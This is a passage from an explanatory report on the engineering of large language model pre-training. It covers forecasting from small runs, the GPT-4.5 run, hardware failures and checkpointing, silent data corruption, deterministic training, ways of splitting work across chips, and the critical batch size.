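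The shared history also removes noise. A lucky start that raised the checkpoint's score raises every branch's score about equally, so it cancels out when the branches are compared. If two branches' scores have a correlation of ρ, the number of runs needed is multiplied by 1 − ρ. At a correlation of 0.9, detecting an effect equal to the noise takes two runs per arm instead of 16.

The team learns only about that one parent model. The branches can't test anything fixed from the beginning, such as the tokenizer or the shape of the network. They are also biased towards data that helps quickly, because a source whose benefit builds up over trillions of tokens may look useless after 40 billion.

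### Faults that small runs miss

When Google trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, in 2022, the loss spiked about twenty times, at irregular intervals and sometimes late in training. Google reported that the smaller versions had no such spikes. After each spike, the team went back to a checkpoint from about 100 steps before it and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data, and the spike did not return.

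The team ran a small branching experiment to test whether bad data alone had caused the spike. It fed the same batches to a different, earlier checkpoint, and no spike appeared. The spike came from the combination of particular data and a particular state of the model, and no small run would have passed through that state.

Later work has made such failures easier to study. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman et al., 2023) reproduced two known types in small models by raising the learning rate, and showed that remedies used at large scale worked there too. This helps with known instabilities, but the large run is still the first test for new ones.

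Rare software faults cause the same difficulty for a simpler reason. If a bug occurs on average once per million chip-hours, it will occur about 70 times in a run of 70 million chip-hours. A test run at 1 per cent of that size has about a 50 per cent chance of missing the bug, and one at 0.1 per cent has a 93 per cent chance.

### Abilities that the loss does not predict

OpenAI forecast one of GPT-4's abilities, how often it would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. Its technical report also described a task where extrapolation would have failed. The task, called hindsight neglect, tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on it than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did very well.

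Pachocki's 2026 post describes the same uncertainty at a much higher level. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and the groundbreaking results began once it moved to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, compared with about 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would arrive at which loss. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70 but writes that he doesn't know what they will be. A laboratory can therefore forecast the loss well and still not know what the model will be able to do.

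Pre-training loss also doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, as with GPT-4o and o1. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet follow the same pattern, scoring 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index at almost equal loss. To forecast a finished model, a laboratory needs a second set of small experiments for reinforcement learning, and a ladder for pre-training loss doesn't help with those.

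### Improvements that depend on scale

Researchers who use a ladder of small runs assume that a change which helps in the smallest runs will help about as much in the largest. This is true if the loss under two recipes approaches the same floor with the same exponent α, because the better recipe then saves the same fraction of compute at every size. If the exponents differ, the fraction saved changes with size.

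Suppose an old recipe's gap above the floor shrinks as compute^(−0.05) and a new recipe's shrinks as compute^(−0.06). To match the new recipe at compute C, the old one needs an amount proportional to C^(0.06/0.05), or C^1.2. The new recipe's advantage therefore grows as C^0.2, or about fourfold for every thousandfold increase in compute. If the new recipe does only as well in a small test as the old one would with 80 per cent of the compute, a laboratory relying on that test alone would reject it. Yet at a thousand times the compute, the old recipe would need 3.2 times as much compute as the new one to match it.

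In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in the most valuable recent change to language modelling. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known innovations one at a time from small models to measure each one's contribution. Together, these innovations explained less than a factor of 10. From their reading of the literature, they estimated that innovations they had not tested added less than another factor of 10.

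They then compared architectures across a range of sizes. Before 2017 the leading language models were LSTMs, which read text one token at a time. The Transformer, which nearly all current models use, processes all the tokens of a training text at once. Its loss fell with a better exponent than the LSTM's, so its advantage grew with scale. The gains from most of the other innovations grew little. By extrapolating to the compute of 2023 and adding estimates from other papers, they accounted for a factor of 6,930, most of it from the switch to Transformers.

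*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay that draws heavily on this work, points out that if a field adopts the Transformer once and then only builds bigger models, a standard measure of algorithmic progress will show steady improvement even though nobody has improved an algorithm. The essay also gives the example of Chinchilla, the 2022 work in which DeepMind researchers corrected the accepted rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. It suggests that the mistake survived so long because it did little harm until runs became very large, and because finding it took an expensive series of large runs.

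The evidence for scale dependence comes from only a few cases, and mostly from one. According to the essay, mixture-of-experts models brought roughly a twofold gain, while five other popular changes together brought less than a 1.5-fold gain. Researchers can judge modest improvements like these reasonably well with small experiments.

Benefits can also shrink with scale. Meta found that ending the training of its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks raised its scores on those benchmarks by 24 and 6.4 per cent. The gain was negligible for the 405-billion-parameter model.

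In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in pre-training Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each, he added up the compute used to train every model for the original paper. About half of the innovations took no more compute than training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half would have been possible on eight H100s.

The experiments in the original Transformer paper, including its ablations, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 at 40 per cent utilisation could do in 28 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers only had to check that they gave the same answers faster. Some of these still needed many chips. ZeRO, which spreads a model's working data across a cluster, took a negligible number of FLOP but needed hardware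 with a peak speed equal to that of about fifty H100s.

Barnett's figures include only published experiments, so they leave out failed ideas and anything that companies kept secret. They also exclude reinforcement learning and the later work that confirmed ideas in larger models, which he notes may often take much more compute than the first discovery. For example, about a day on one modern chip was enough to show that the Transformer worked, but most of its value appeared only in models that used millions of times more compute.

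Experiments are getting larger, too. The compute used for innovations that needed appreciable training grew by a factor of 2.5 a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). That is faster than hardware gets cheaper, but half the growth rate of frontier runs. If both trends continue, the typical published experiment will halve annually in size relative to the largest run, and laboratories will have to extrapolate further each year.

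### GPT-4.5, a large bet made once

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, shows how these methods work when the result depends on one very large run. The *GPT-4.5 system card* called it OpenAI's largest model yet and said its pre-training went further than GPT-4o's.

Three of its developers, Alex Paino, Amin Tootoonchian and Daniel Selsam, described the project in a video that OpenAI published that April. Work began about two years before the release, with the aim of making a model ten times smarter than GPT-4, and the team did several large trial runs to reduce the risk. Tootoonchian said the team still started the final run with unsolved problems, which he described as normal. Waiting for a perfect system would have delayed the model too long, so the team fixed things during the run. Only then did it learn which methods scaled better than others.

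The run failed with several different symptoms, which engineers took for separate bugs. All of them came from one error in the ordinary summing function of PyTorch, the public software library on which the training code was built. When the engineers voted on the most likely cause, this one got the fewest votes. The error occurred only when the data sent the calculation down a rarely used path, and millions of people had used the function without noticing it. Fixing it cleared up all the symptoms.

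The team also said that retraining a model as good as GPT-4 would now take only five to ten people. Training the original took most of the company. Much of the difficulty of a frontier run is in solving problems for the first time, and a laboratory that has solved them has less reason to repeat the run.

OpenAI's team judged GPT-4.5 by its loss instead of public benchmarks. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* explains that models trained on much of the internet have often seen the benchmark questions or close variants of them. The team therefore measured perplexity on private data that it kept out of training, including OpenAI's own code.

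GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, so the bet succeeded by that measure. With one run of each, a gap of that size is detectable under the sample-size formula if the seed noise is below about 0.007. GPT-4o is a better comparison than GPT-4 because OpenAI changed its tokenizer between the two, and token length affects the loss per token.

Many people were still disappointed. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* (2024) describes early press reports that OpenAI's Orion model beat earlier models, but by much less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later confirmed that Orion was GPT-4.5. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in summer 2025, used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. Some commentators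 concluded that scaling had stopped working.

SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, interpreted the same events differently, reporting that the large models had trained well and that laboratories were using them to generate data for smaller models that were cheaper to serve. The loss figures, published almost two years later, support the view that scaling still worked. Pre-training had produced models that predicted text better, but reinforcement learning was improving the finished models faster and for less money. In 2025 outsiders couldn't distinguish this explanation from a flawed recipe or an unlucky run.

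*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses OpenAI published for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. At the new rate, OpenAI would match the drop in loss from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 in a little over two months.

OpenAI mostly credits long-term research and investment in compute, with a smaller contribution from AI doing some of the work. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, gw (2026) similarly suggests that the company had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research all at once, on a much larger stock of chips. This is plausible and requires no sudden change in how research is done. But the published losses can't be used to test it, because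 each comes from a different model with its own data, size and methods. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute, which would at least show how much of the fall came from bigger runs.

Properly separating the effect of the recipe from that of the compute would take two more experiments. One would train a model with the 2026 recipe and the compute of 2024, which OpenAI could now do with a small part of its chips. The other would use the 2024 recipe with the compute of 2026 and would cost as much as a new flagship model.

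## Hardware failures and the difficulty of rerunning a job exactly

Even a laboratory with the money for a second run would struggle to make it identical to the first. On a large cluster, a chip fails every few hours or more often. The job then restarts from a saved copy, perhaps on different machines, and may add numbers in a different order from then on, so its results can differ. Failures also make every large run more expensive, because the laboratory pays full rent for thousands of working chips that sit idle while the job recovers.

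### Why one failed chip stops the run

Training is usually synchronous, meaning that the chips pool their gradients after every step and none can begin the next until all have finished. When a model is too large for one chip, each chip also holds a piece that others need. If one chip fails, the rest can't complete the step. Ordinary communication software also fixes the list of participating chips when the job starts, so the job can't continue without the failed one. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that every chip then has to rebuild its connections and return to the last checkpoint.

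Meta published the best-known failure record in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, the job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of the stops. The other 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours, and about 78 per cent of them came from confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

That is one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, or almost six years of continuous work for a single chip. If chips fail independently, a cluster's time between failures is 50,000 hours divided by the number of chips, which comes to 30 minutes for 100,000 chips and 3 minutes for a million. Measurements cited in *SPARe* (2026) confirm this inverse relationship for jobs of more than 32 GPUs. For 480 GPUs, the rule predicts a failure about every four days. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware trouble almost every week while training a 65-billion-parameter model on that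 many.

The failure rate per chip varies between clusters. *TrainMover* (2024) quotes a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for a 1,024-GPU job, or one per 8,000 chip-hours, six times the Llama 3 rate. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a more recent job on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs to a server, that is one per 83,000 chip-hours.

### How often to save

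A checkpoint for restarting holds the parameters, the running averages that the update method keeps, and the job's position in the data. If a job saves rarely, each failure destroys a lot of work, but if it saves constantly, it has little time left for training. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* derives the best compromise. Let c be the time a save takes, t the time between saves, and M the average time between failures. Saving uses a fraction c/t of the time. A failure comes on average halfway between two saves and wastes t/2, and this happens once every M, so:

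fraction of time lost = c/t + t/(2M)

The loss is smallest where the slope of this expression is zero:

t = √(2cM)

At that interval the loss is √(2c/M). The table applies the rule at the Llama 3 failure rate to a save that stops training for a minute and to the 2.5-second save that Epoch AI estimates for Llama 3 405B.

| Chips | Time between failures | Length of a save | Best interval | Time lost |
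|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 1 minute | 19 minutes | 10% |
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 2.5 seconds | 4 minutes | 2% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 1 minute | 8 minutes | 26% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 2.5 seconds | 1.6 minutes | 5% |

This loss grows only with the square root of the number of chips. Epoch AI concludes that failures won't limit the size of training runs, because if each save takes 2.5 seconds, a job would need about 70 million GPUs before dealing with failures took more effort than training.

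The formula leaves out the time spent restarting, which adds a fractional loss equal to the length of the restart divided by M. A ten-minute restart would take up about 5 per cent of the time at Llama 3's scale and a third of it at 100,000 chips. This loss grows in proportion to the number of chips, and faster saving does not reduce it.

### Keeping the run going

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has almost eliminated the slowdown from saving a run's training state. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that copies the state into ordinary computer memory while the GPUs keep working, then sends a second copy to another machine when training isn't using the network. In tests on up to 16,384 GPUs, saving after every step slowed training by less than 0.9 per cent.

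The company also keeps spare machines ready, already tested and loaded with the software. Machines mostly fail one at a time, so it needs only a few spares. For a job on 1,024 machines, four cover 99 per cent of cases. With these measures and quicker diagnosis, a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97 per cent of its time making progress.

When chips fail, Google's system continues the run without them. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), hardware failures interrupted that model's training several times an hour. Each time, the system dropped the affected group of chips and lost tens of seconds, whereas waiting for replacements would have taken ten minutes or more. Training then ran at about 97 per cent of full speed until the group returned. Over the whole run, the chips spent 93.4 per cent of the time computing. About half of the remaining time went on these reconfigurations, and the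 other half on rare cases where a reconfiguration failed.

Meta tested a similar method on 98,000 H100s. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes and that an ordinary restart would take up to 10 minutes, leaving as little as 44 per cent of the time for training. Restarts get slower as clusters grow. Opening all the connections takes 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

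Their method divides the cluster into 12 replicas, each with a complete copy of the model, and restarts only the one with the fault. In an 18-minute period, the whole cluster stalls for 3 minutes, 11 replicas work for the next 7, and all 12 work for the remaining 8. Effective training time is therefore (8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18, or 80 per cent. A returning replica copies the current state from a healthy one and contributes a gradient of zero to its first step, so the others don't have to wait for it to catch up.

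If the 40 per cent utilisation for the 29-day run on 100,000 H100s applies only while training is progressing, the run would take 66 days at 44 per cent effective training time, 36 days at 80 per cent and 30 days at 97 per cent.

The benefit of Meta's method depends on the failure rate, though. A failure every 18 minutes implies almost three times as many failures per chip as in the company's own 32,000-GPU job. At that job's rate, 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 50 minutes, and ordinary ten-minute restarts would already leave 80 per cent of the time for training. Epoch AI notes that newly installed hardware fails more often, which might explain part of the difference between the two rates.

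Meta also checked whether missing replicas harm the finished model. In training runs on 256 GPUs, missing replicas caused some short-term fluctuation but no lasting loss of quality. The researchers had to extrapolate from these smaller runs because "almost no labs or companies can afford to run multiple experiments at full scale".

### Faults that give no warning

In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong number without any error signal, and training continues with that number. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) trace lasting faults of this kind to manufacturing defects that escaped testing and to wear over a chip's life. The damage depends on which bit is wrong. In their example, flipping one bit turns 3.141 into 3,248, while flipping others changes a value only slightly.

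When Google trained its first Gemini models, it expected silent data corruption to affect training every week or two, according to *Gemini* (2023). For Gemini 2.5, its software immediately repeated any step with suspicious readings. The software repeated about 0.25 per cent of steps, and 6 per cent of those repeats revealed real corruption, so corruption was found in roughly one step in 6,700. This rate is a minimum, because corruption that left the readings normal would not have triggered a repeat.

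Such faults can take days to find. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, which engineers eventually traced to seven servers. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped above ten million.

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied 15 faulty servers that a cloud provider had taken out of service. They paired each with a healthy server and trained the same model on both, using software that fixed the order of every operation so that any difference had to come from the fault. In the worst case, the error in one step's gradient was 5.1 per cent of the gradient's size. The pre-training loss on the faulty servers was nearly identical to that on the healthy ones, even as the parameters drifted apart.

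They also fine-tuned an existing model on question-answering tasks. On most faulty servers, the resulting models were about as accurate as those trained on the healthy server, and their answers differed no more than if the training data had been in a different order. But on one faulty server, the loss spiked near the end of training on one task, and the finished model got every question wrong.

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately flipped bits in two models of about 130 million parameters to find out which errors last. Errors in the queries and keys, which a Transformer compares to decide how much attention each token gets, barely affected the loss at first but did the most damage by the end, so watching the loss is a poor way to catch them. Errors in most other parts of the forward pass caused larger jumps in the loss, which later training mostly repaired.

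Tyagi and colleagues simulated lasting hardware defects in 7,664 small training runs. The models tolerated rare errors, but training broke down even at moderate error rates when the faults were in certain circuits or the run used certain number formats. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) found in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that detecting harmful updates and recomputing the latest step largely protected models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

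These models are far smaller than frontier ones, so the exact thresholds may not apply to larger models. But the results suggest that a large run could match its forecast loss and still contain corruption.

### Why the same seed gives a different model

Even if every chip works perfectly and a laboratory repeats a run with the same code, data and seed, the second model will usually differ from the first. Computers round after each addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions, which can vary between runs.

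BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, keeps eight significant binary digits. It can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. But adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives a similar case where the order of addition matters in BF16 but not in a 32-bit format. More precise formats reduce these differences but don't eliminate them.

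Many things can change the order of addition during training. Changing the number of chips changes how the gradients are grouped before the final sum. Kernels, the low-level programs that run on a chip, may split a long sum differently for a different batch size or chip model. The order also depends on timing when several processors add to the same total as soon as each one finishes.

These differences are tiny at first, but each step passes them on to the next. If a relative difference of one part in ten million doubled every hundred steps (an illustrative rate), it would be as large as the parameters after about 2,300 steps. Ma and colleagues found that one faulty server matched its healthy partner exactly for 450 steps, then quickly drifted away. Most of the other faulty servers drifted at similar rates, although their faults varied widely in frequency and size. They concluded that the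 training process itself was amplifying the errors.

*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes how two training runs that differ only in ordinary rounding end as meaningfully different models. A retrained model gets some examples wrong that the original got right.

Reinforcement learning adds another source of divergence because the model generates its own training text. A rounding difference that changes one token can change the rest of the attempt and its grade. Laboratories also often use separate software for generating text and for training, and *Detent* (2026) notes that the two assign different probabilities to the same tokens.

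### Deterministic training

Engineers can remove this variation by fixing the order of additions in every sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model family, explains how its developers did this. In the backward pass of attention, processors usually add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. DeepSeek gives each processor its own storage, then adds the results in a fixed order. In mixture-of-experts layers, chips normally compete for positions in a shared receiving area. DeepSeek's software determines the token order beforehand and gives each sender a separate area. The report describes the slowdown as "minimal performance overhead".

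Other versions have slowed computation much more. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, made a model's output independent of the other requests sharing its server. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the throughput penalty of the first implementation at about 61.5 per cent. *Taming Bitwise Behavior* reports Intel's warning that fixing the order of operations in its mathematics library can more than halve the library's speed. Meta uses deterministic training only on single servers, to find faulty ones, and has to switch off fast attention routines to do so. DeepSeek's better result suggests that much of the slowdown comes from unoptimised software.

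A deterministic training run normally gives the same result only when it is repeated on the same setup. *OPEN-1B* (2026) distinguishes this from bitwise reproducibility, which means getting exactly the same result on different hardware. It describes a billion-parameter model trained so that anyone can recompute any pre-training step on Nvidia GPUs, ordinary processors or Apple chips. *CertiSum* (2026) extends bitwise-identical training to a 4-bit number format, across different platforms and ways of dividing the work among chips. It also finds that 4-bit training is more sensitive to that division than BF16 training, so exact reruns will get harder as laboratories move to lower-precision formats.

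If a run can be reproduced exactly, an auditor can check it without repeating all of it. In a run of 3.75 million steps, recomputing 3,000 random steps would take 0.08 per cent of the original compute. If one step in a thousand were wrong, the auditor would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error, but a single altered step would almost certainly go undetected. The developer would have to supply the saved state from before each checked step.

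Even with deterministic arithmetic, an exact rerun would have to repeat any changes engineers made to the code and training settings during the original run, at the same steps. Wan and colleagues describe a job on 1,000 GPUs that restarted so often that it was split into 28 runs over ten days, partly because engineers kept making such changes. ByteDance keeps a record of code changes and, after an update, sometimes reruns the last few steps to check that the loss still matches bit for bit.

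Elastic training makes an exact rerun even harder, because the data in each step can depend on which replicas were working. *ElasWave* (2025) describes software that redistributes the work and the random-number settings after a failure, so that the randomness stays equivalent. With Meta's method, an exact rerun would have to remove the same replicas at the same moments.

### Hardware features that would help

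Faster recovery would save more time than eliminating any single type of fault. Meta estimates that a 100,000-GPU job would fail once every 18 minutes. At that rate, halving the ten-minute restart would raise effective training time from 44 to 72 per cent. High-bandwidth memory caused 22.9 per cent of the interruptions in the company's 32,000-GPU job, more than any other component. If the mix of faults were the same at 100,000 GPUs, eliminating memory faults would raise effective time only to 57 per cent, and eliminating switch and cable faults only to 47 per cent.

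Better isolation of faulty links could still make recovery faster. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) discusses link flapping, in which a connection repeatedly fails and comes back. GPUs lack the control logic to drop and restore these connections, so Meta had to move those decisions to ordinary processors. Chips that could make those decisions themselves would avoid many full restarts.

Built-in self-tests could find chips that corrupt data sooner. Nvidia's diagnostic tool catches only 70 per cent of them in ByteDance's clusters, so ByteDance also has each machine run one training step of a small model and compares the results bit for bit. Testing before a run is not enough, since some of Ma and colleagues' servers passed at first and failed only after they had been used in training. A quick test that chips could run during pauses would limit how long a new fault went unnoticed.

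Memory uses codes that detect and correct errors, but mistakes in arithmetic are harder to catch. One method compares the column sums of a matrix product with the same sums calculated in a way that takes far less computation. Because of rounding, the two rarely match exactly, so the check has to allow small differences and can miss small errors. Ma and colleagues found that this check did not detect corruption reliably and suggested recomputing some of the work on an extra replica. In a cluster with 12 replicas, that would take about 8 per cent more chips. Xia and colleagues recompute only the queries and keys and use checks that need less computation elsewhere, which adds 1.65 to 6.76 per cent to the running time. Building error detection into the arithmetic units could avoid much of this repeated work.

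*Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) argues for building determinism into hardware as well. For example, a chip could keep enough digits to hold an exact sum and round only once, at the end, so that the order of addition wouldn't affect the result. DeepSeek's software already achieves determinism with little loss of performance on a fixed arrangement of chips. Hardware support would be most useful in runs that move to different chips after a failure, because each move can change the order of addition.

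## Why adding chips shortens a run only up to a point

Shorter runs could make repeats more practical. Under the formula for run time, ten times as many chips would finish a run in a tenth of the time only if utilisation stayed the same. As a run spreads over more chips, each chip's share of the arithmetic shrinks faster than the amount of data it has to exchange with the others, so utilisation eventually falls. Some of the work also has to happen in order, however many chips the laboratory has.

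### Four ways to divide the work

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe four ways to divide training among chips and argue that there are no others. Software can split a single matrix multiplication by dividing either the data or the parameter matrix. It can also assign different multiplications to different chips, by layer or by expert.

Data parallelism divides the batch among replicas of the model, which combine their gradients after every step. In the most efficient exchange, each chip receives about two numbers for every parameter it holds, however many replicas there are. Doubling the replicas without enlarging the batch therefore halves each chip's arithmetic but leaves its traffic about the same. Every replica also stores the same parameters, which uses a lot of memory.

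Tensor parallelism divides the matrices inside each layer among chips. Each chip multiplies by its own block of parameters, and the chips then add up their partial results before the next multiplication. They do this in every layer, so laboratories usually keep tensor parallelism within a group of chips joined by the fastest links. Spreading the matrices over four times as many chips cuts each chip's arithmetic to a quarter but the data it exchanges with other chips only to half. Each chip also computes more slowly on smaller blocks, because it uses each number it fetches from memory fewer times.

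Pipeline parallelism divides the model by depth. Each group of chips, called a stage, holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the next stage. This takes little communication, but the stages spend time waiting for one another. If the whole batch went through in one piece, only one stage would be working at any moment. Software therefore cuts the batch into microbatches and sends them in one after another. The last stage waits (stages − 1) turns for its first microbatch, then works for as many turns as there are microbatches. The backward pass is the same in reverse, so:

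idle fraction = (stages − 1) ÷ (stages − 1 + microbatches)

With 16 pipeline stages, the chips are idle 94 per cent of the time when there is only one microbatch. Idle time falls to 48 per cent with 16 microbatches, 19 per cent with 64, and 5 per cent with 285.

Better schedules reduce idle time. If each stage holds four separate groups of layers instead of one, every microbatch goes through the pipeline four times and counts as four in the formula. This cuts idle time with 64 microbatches to 5.5 per cent, but pipeline traffic rises about fourfold. A newer schedule splits the backward pass into its two calculations. Each stage first computes the gradient of the previous stage's outputs, which is all that stage needs to continue, and computes the gradient of its own parameters when it would otherwise be idle. This can eliminate idle time with 31 microbatches for 16 stages, but uses about twice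 as much memory as the four-group schedule.

Expert parallelism puts the different experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. Each token's data travels to the chips that hold its experts, and the results travel back. If the model sends too many tokens to one expert, the chips holding the others have to wait. *HAPMoE* (2026) notes that the distribution of tokens can drift during training, so an initially balanced load can become uneven.

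Developers usually discourage imbalance by adding a penalty to the loss, but this can fail. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes a run at Ai2 in which the penalty fell while the imbalance grew.

Large runs combine several of these methods. Tao and colleagues used data, expert and pipeline parallelism to train models with up to 1.2 trillion parameters on as many as 512 GPUs. They also tried the usual way of reducing communication delays, which is to communicate and do arithmetic at the same time, but this sometimes slowed the arithmetic by more than the time it saved.

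Erdil and Schneider-Joseph worked out the best way to combine the methods in a large dense run when network traffic is the only concern. With 16 times as many chips, a laboratory should use twice as much data parallelism, twice as much pipeline parallelism and four times as much tensor parallelism. Each chip then does a sixteenth of the arithmetic but handles an eighth of the traffic. Once the links are full, 16 times the chips make the run only eight times faster, and the laboratory pays for twice as many chip-hours.

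### Two chains that chips cannot share

Under all of these methods, training must still compute the layers in order and make its updates one after another. Pipeline parallelism keeps more chips busy, but it does not get any one microbatch through the layers sooner.

Developers can shorten the first sequence by building models with fewer, wider layers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much this would lower the models' quality. They fitted a curve to the models DeepMind trained for its Chinchilla work and found that the number of layers grew as the 0.27th power of the number of parameters, so a model with ten times the parameters would have nearly twice as many layers.

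The sequence of updates gets shorter if each update uses more data, because the same amount of text then takes fewer updates. Larger batches also give data and pipeline parallelism more to divide. How much a laboratory can speed up a run therefore depends heavily on how large a batch can get before further increases stop helping.

### The critical batch size

The gradient from a batch is an estimate of the gradient over all possible text. Doubling a small batch makes each update much more useful, because the estimate is mostly noise. Once the batch is very large, the estimate is already accurate, and doubling it again mostly wastes computation.

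McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula. If the laboratory chooses the best learning rate for each batch size, one update reduces the loss by:

improvement = greatest possible improvement ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)

In its simplest form, the noise scale is the total variance of the gradient between examples, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. When the batch size equals the noise scale, an update achieves half of what an infinitely large batch would. The theory predicts that this is also roughly the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches save few updates. Over a whole run:

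data needed = minimum data × (1 + batch ÷ critical batch)

updates needed = minimum updates × (1 + critical batch ÷ batch)

| Batch size | Data needed | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of critical | 1.1 × minimum | 11 × minimum |
| Critical | 2 × minimum | 2 × minimum |
| Twice critical | 3 × minimum | 1.5 × minimum |
| Ten times critical | 11 × minimum | 1.1 × minimum |

Suppose a laboratory is training at the critical batch size and doubles both the batch and the number of chips. If each update takes as long as before, the run finishes 25 per cent sooner but uses 50 per cent more compute.

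McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on image recognition, language, games and other tasks. It predicted the largest useful batch to within about an order of magnitude. The noise scale grew as the loss fell during training.

Later measurements on language models suggest that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of training text and little on the size of the model. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025), based on hundreds of models trained at the chip company Cerebras, found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens. With a hundred times as much text, batches can be about ten times as large, but the run still needs about ten times as many updates.

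A separate group led by Hanlin Zhang had found almost the same exponent in 2024. It defined the critical batch size more strictly, as the size at which a run needs 20 per cent more data than the minimum. Bergsma and colleagues quote that group's formula as 22.91 × tokens^0.47. For 15 trillion tokens, it gives a batch of about 36 million tokens, nine times the 4 million assumed so far for Llama 3 70B. But the formula comes from a model with 302 million parameters, so applying it to Llama 3 70B is a long extrapolation.

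If the critical batch size depends on the amount of training text, a laboratory that wants to finish sooner may do better to train a smaller model on more text. Bergsma and colleagues found that such models could reach a given loss sooner than models with the balance of size and data that takes the least compute, because the smaller models can use larger batches.

Second, the noise scale turned out to be a poor estimate of the critical batch size for language models. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly. They took checkpoints of two Ai2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and trained copies of each for another 2 billion tokens with different batch sizes. They defined the critical batch size as the largest that raised the loss by no more than 0.01. It was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly,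 and levelled off at a batch size of around 17 million tokens. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower than the measured values.

A tolerance of 0.01 is fairly generous, since it is more than a third of the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. But Merrill and colleagues also tested the practical consequence by training the smaller model again and doubling the batch size at two points as the critical size grew. The new run took 43 per cent fewer updates than the original and ended with a slightly lower loss.

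A batch can also be too small. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes the critical batch size from the optimal one, which gives the best final model. When Bergsma and colleagues trained a 610-million-parameter model on a fixed amount of text, the loss was lower with 252 sequences per batch (2.563) than with 63 (2.579) or 8,064 (2.891), although in theory the smallest batches use data most efficiently.

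How large a batch can usefully get also depends on the update method. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) compared a version of Adam with two newer methods. Adam scales the update to each parameter separately. Muon, one of the newer methods, treats each matrix as a whole and evens out the strength of the update in different directions. Adam's results got worse as batches grew, while the newer methods still trained well with batches of up to 100 million tokens.

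In one test, a 72-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained on a trillion tokens reached a lower loss with Muon and 50-million-token batches than with Adam and 25-million-token batches. But only the Muon run started with small batches and increased them gradually, so Muon may not account for all of the improvement. In a three-trillion-token test of a smaller model, larger batches did worse than smaller ones at first but eventually did better.

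Mixture-of-experts models may tolerate large batches because each expert sees only part of the batch. If every token uses 8 of 256 experts, a batch of 100 million tokens gives each expert about 3 million. The parts of the model that every token uses still train on the full 100 million, so they don't get this benefit.

### A ceiling on efficient runs

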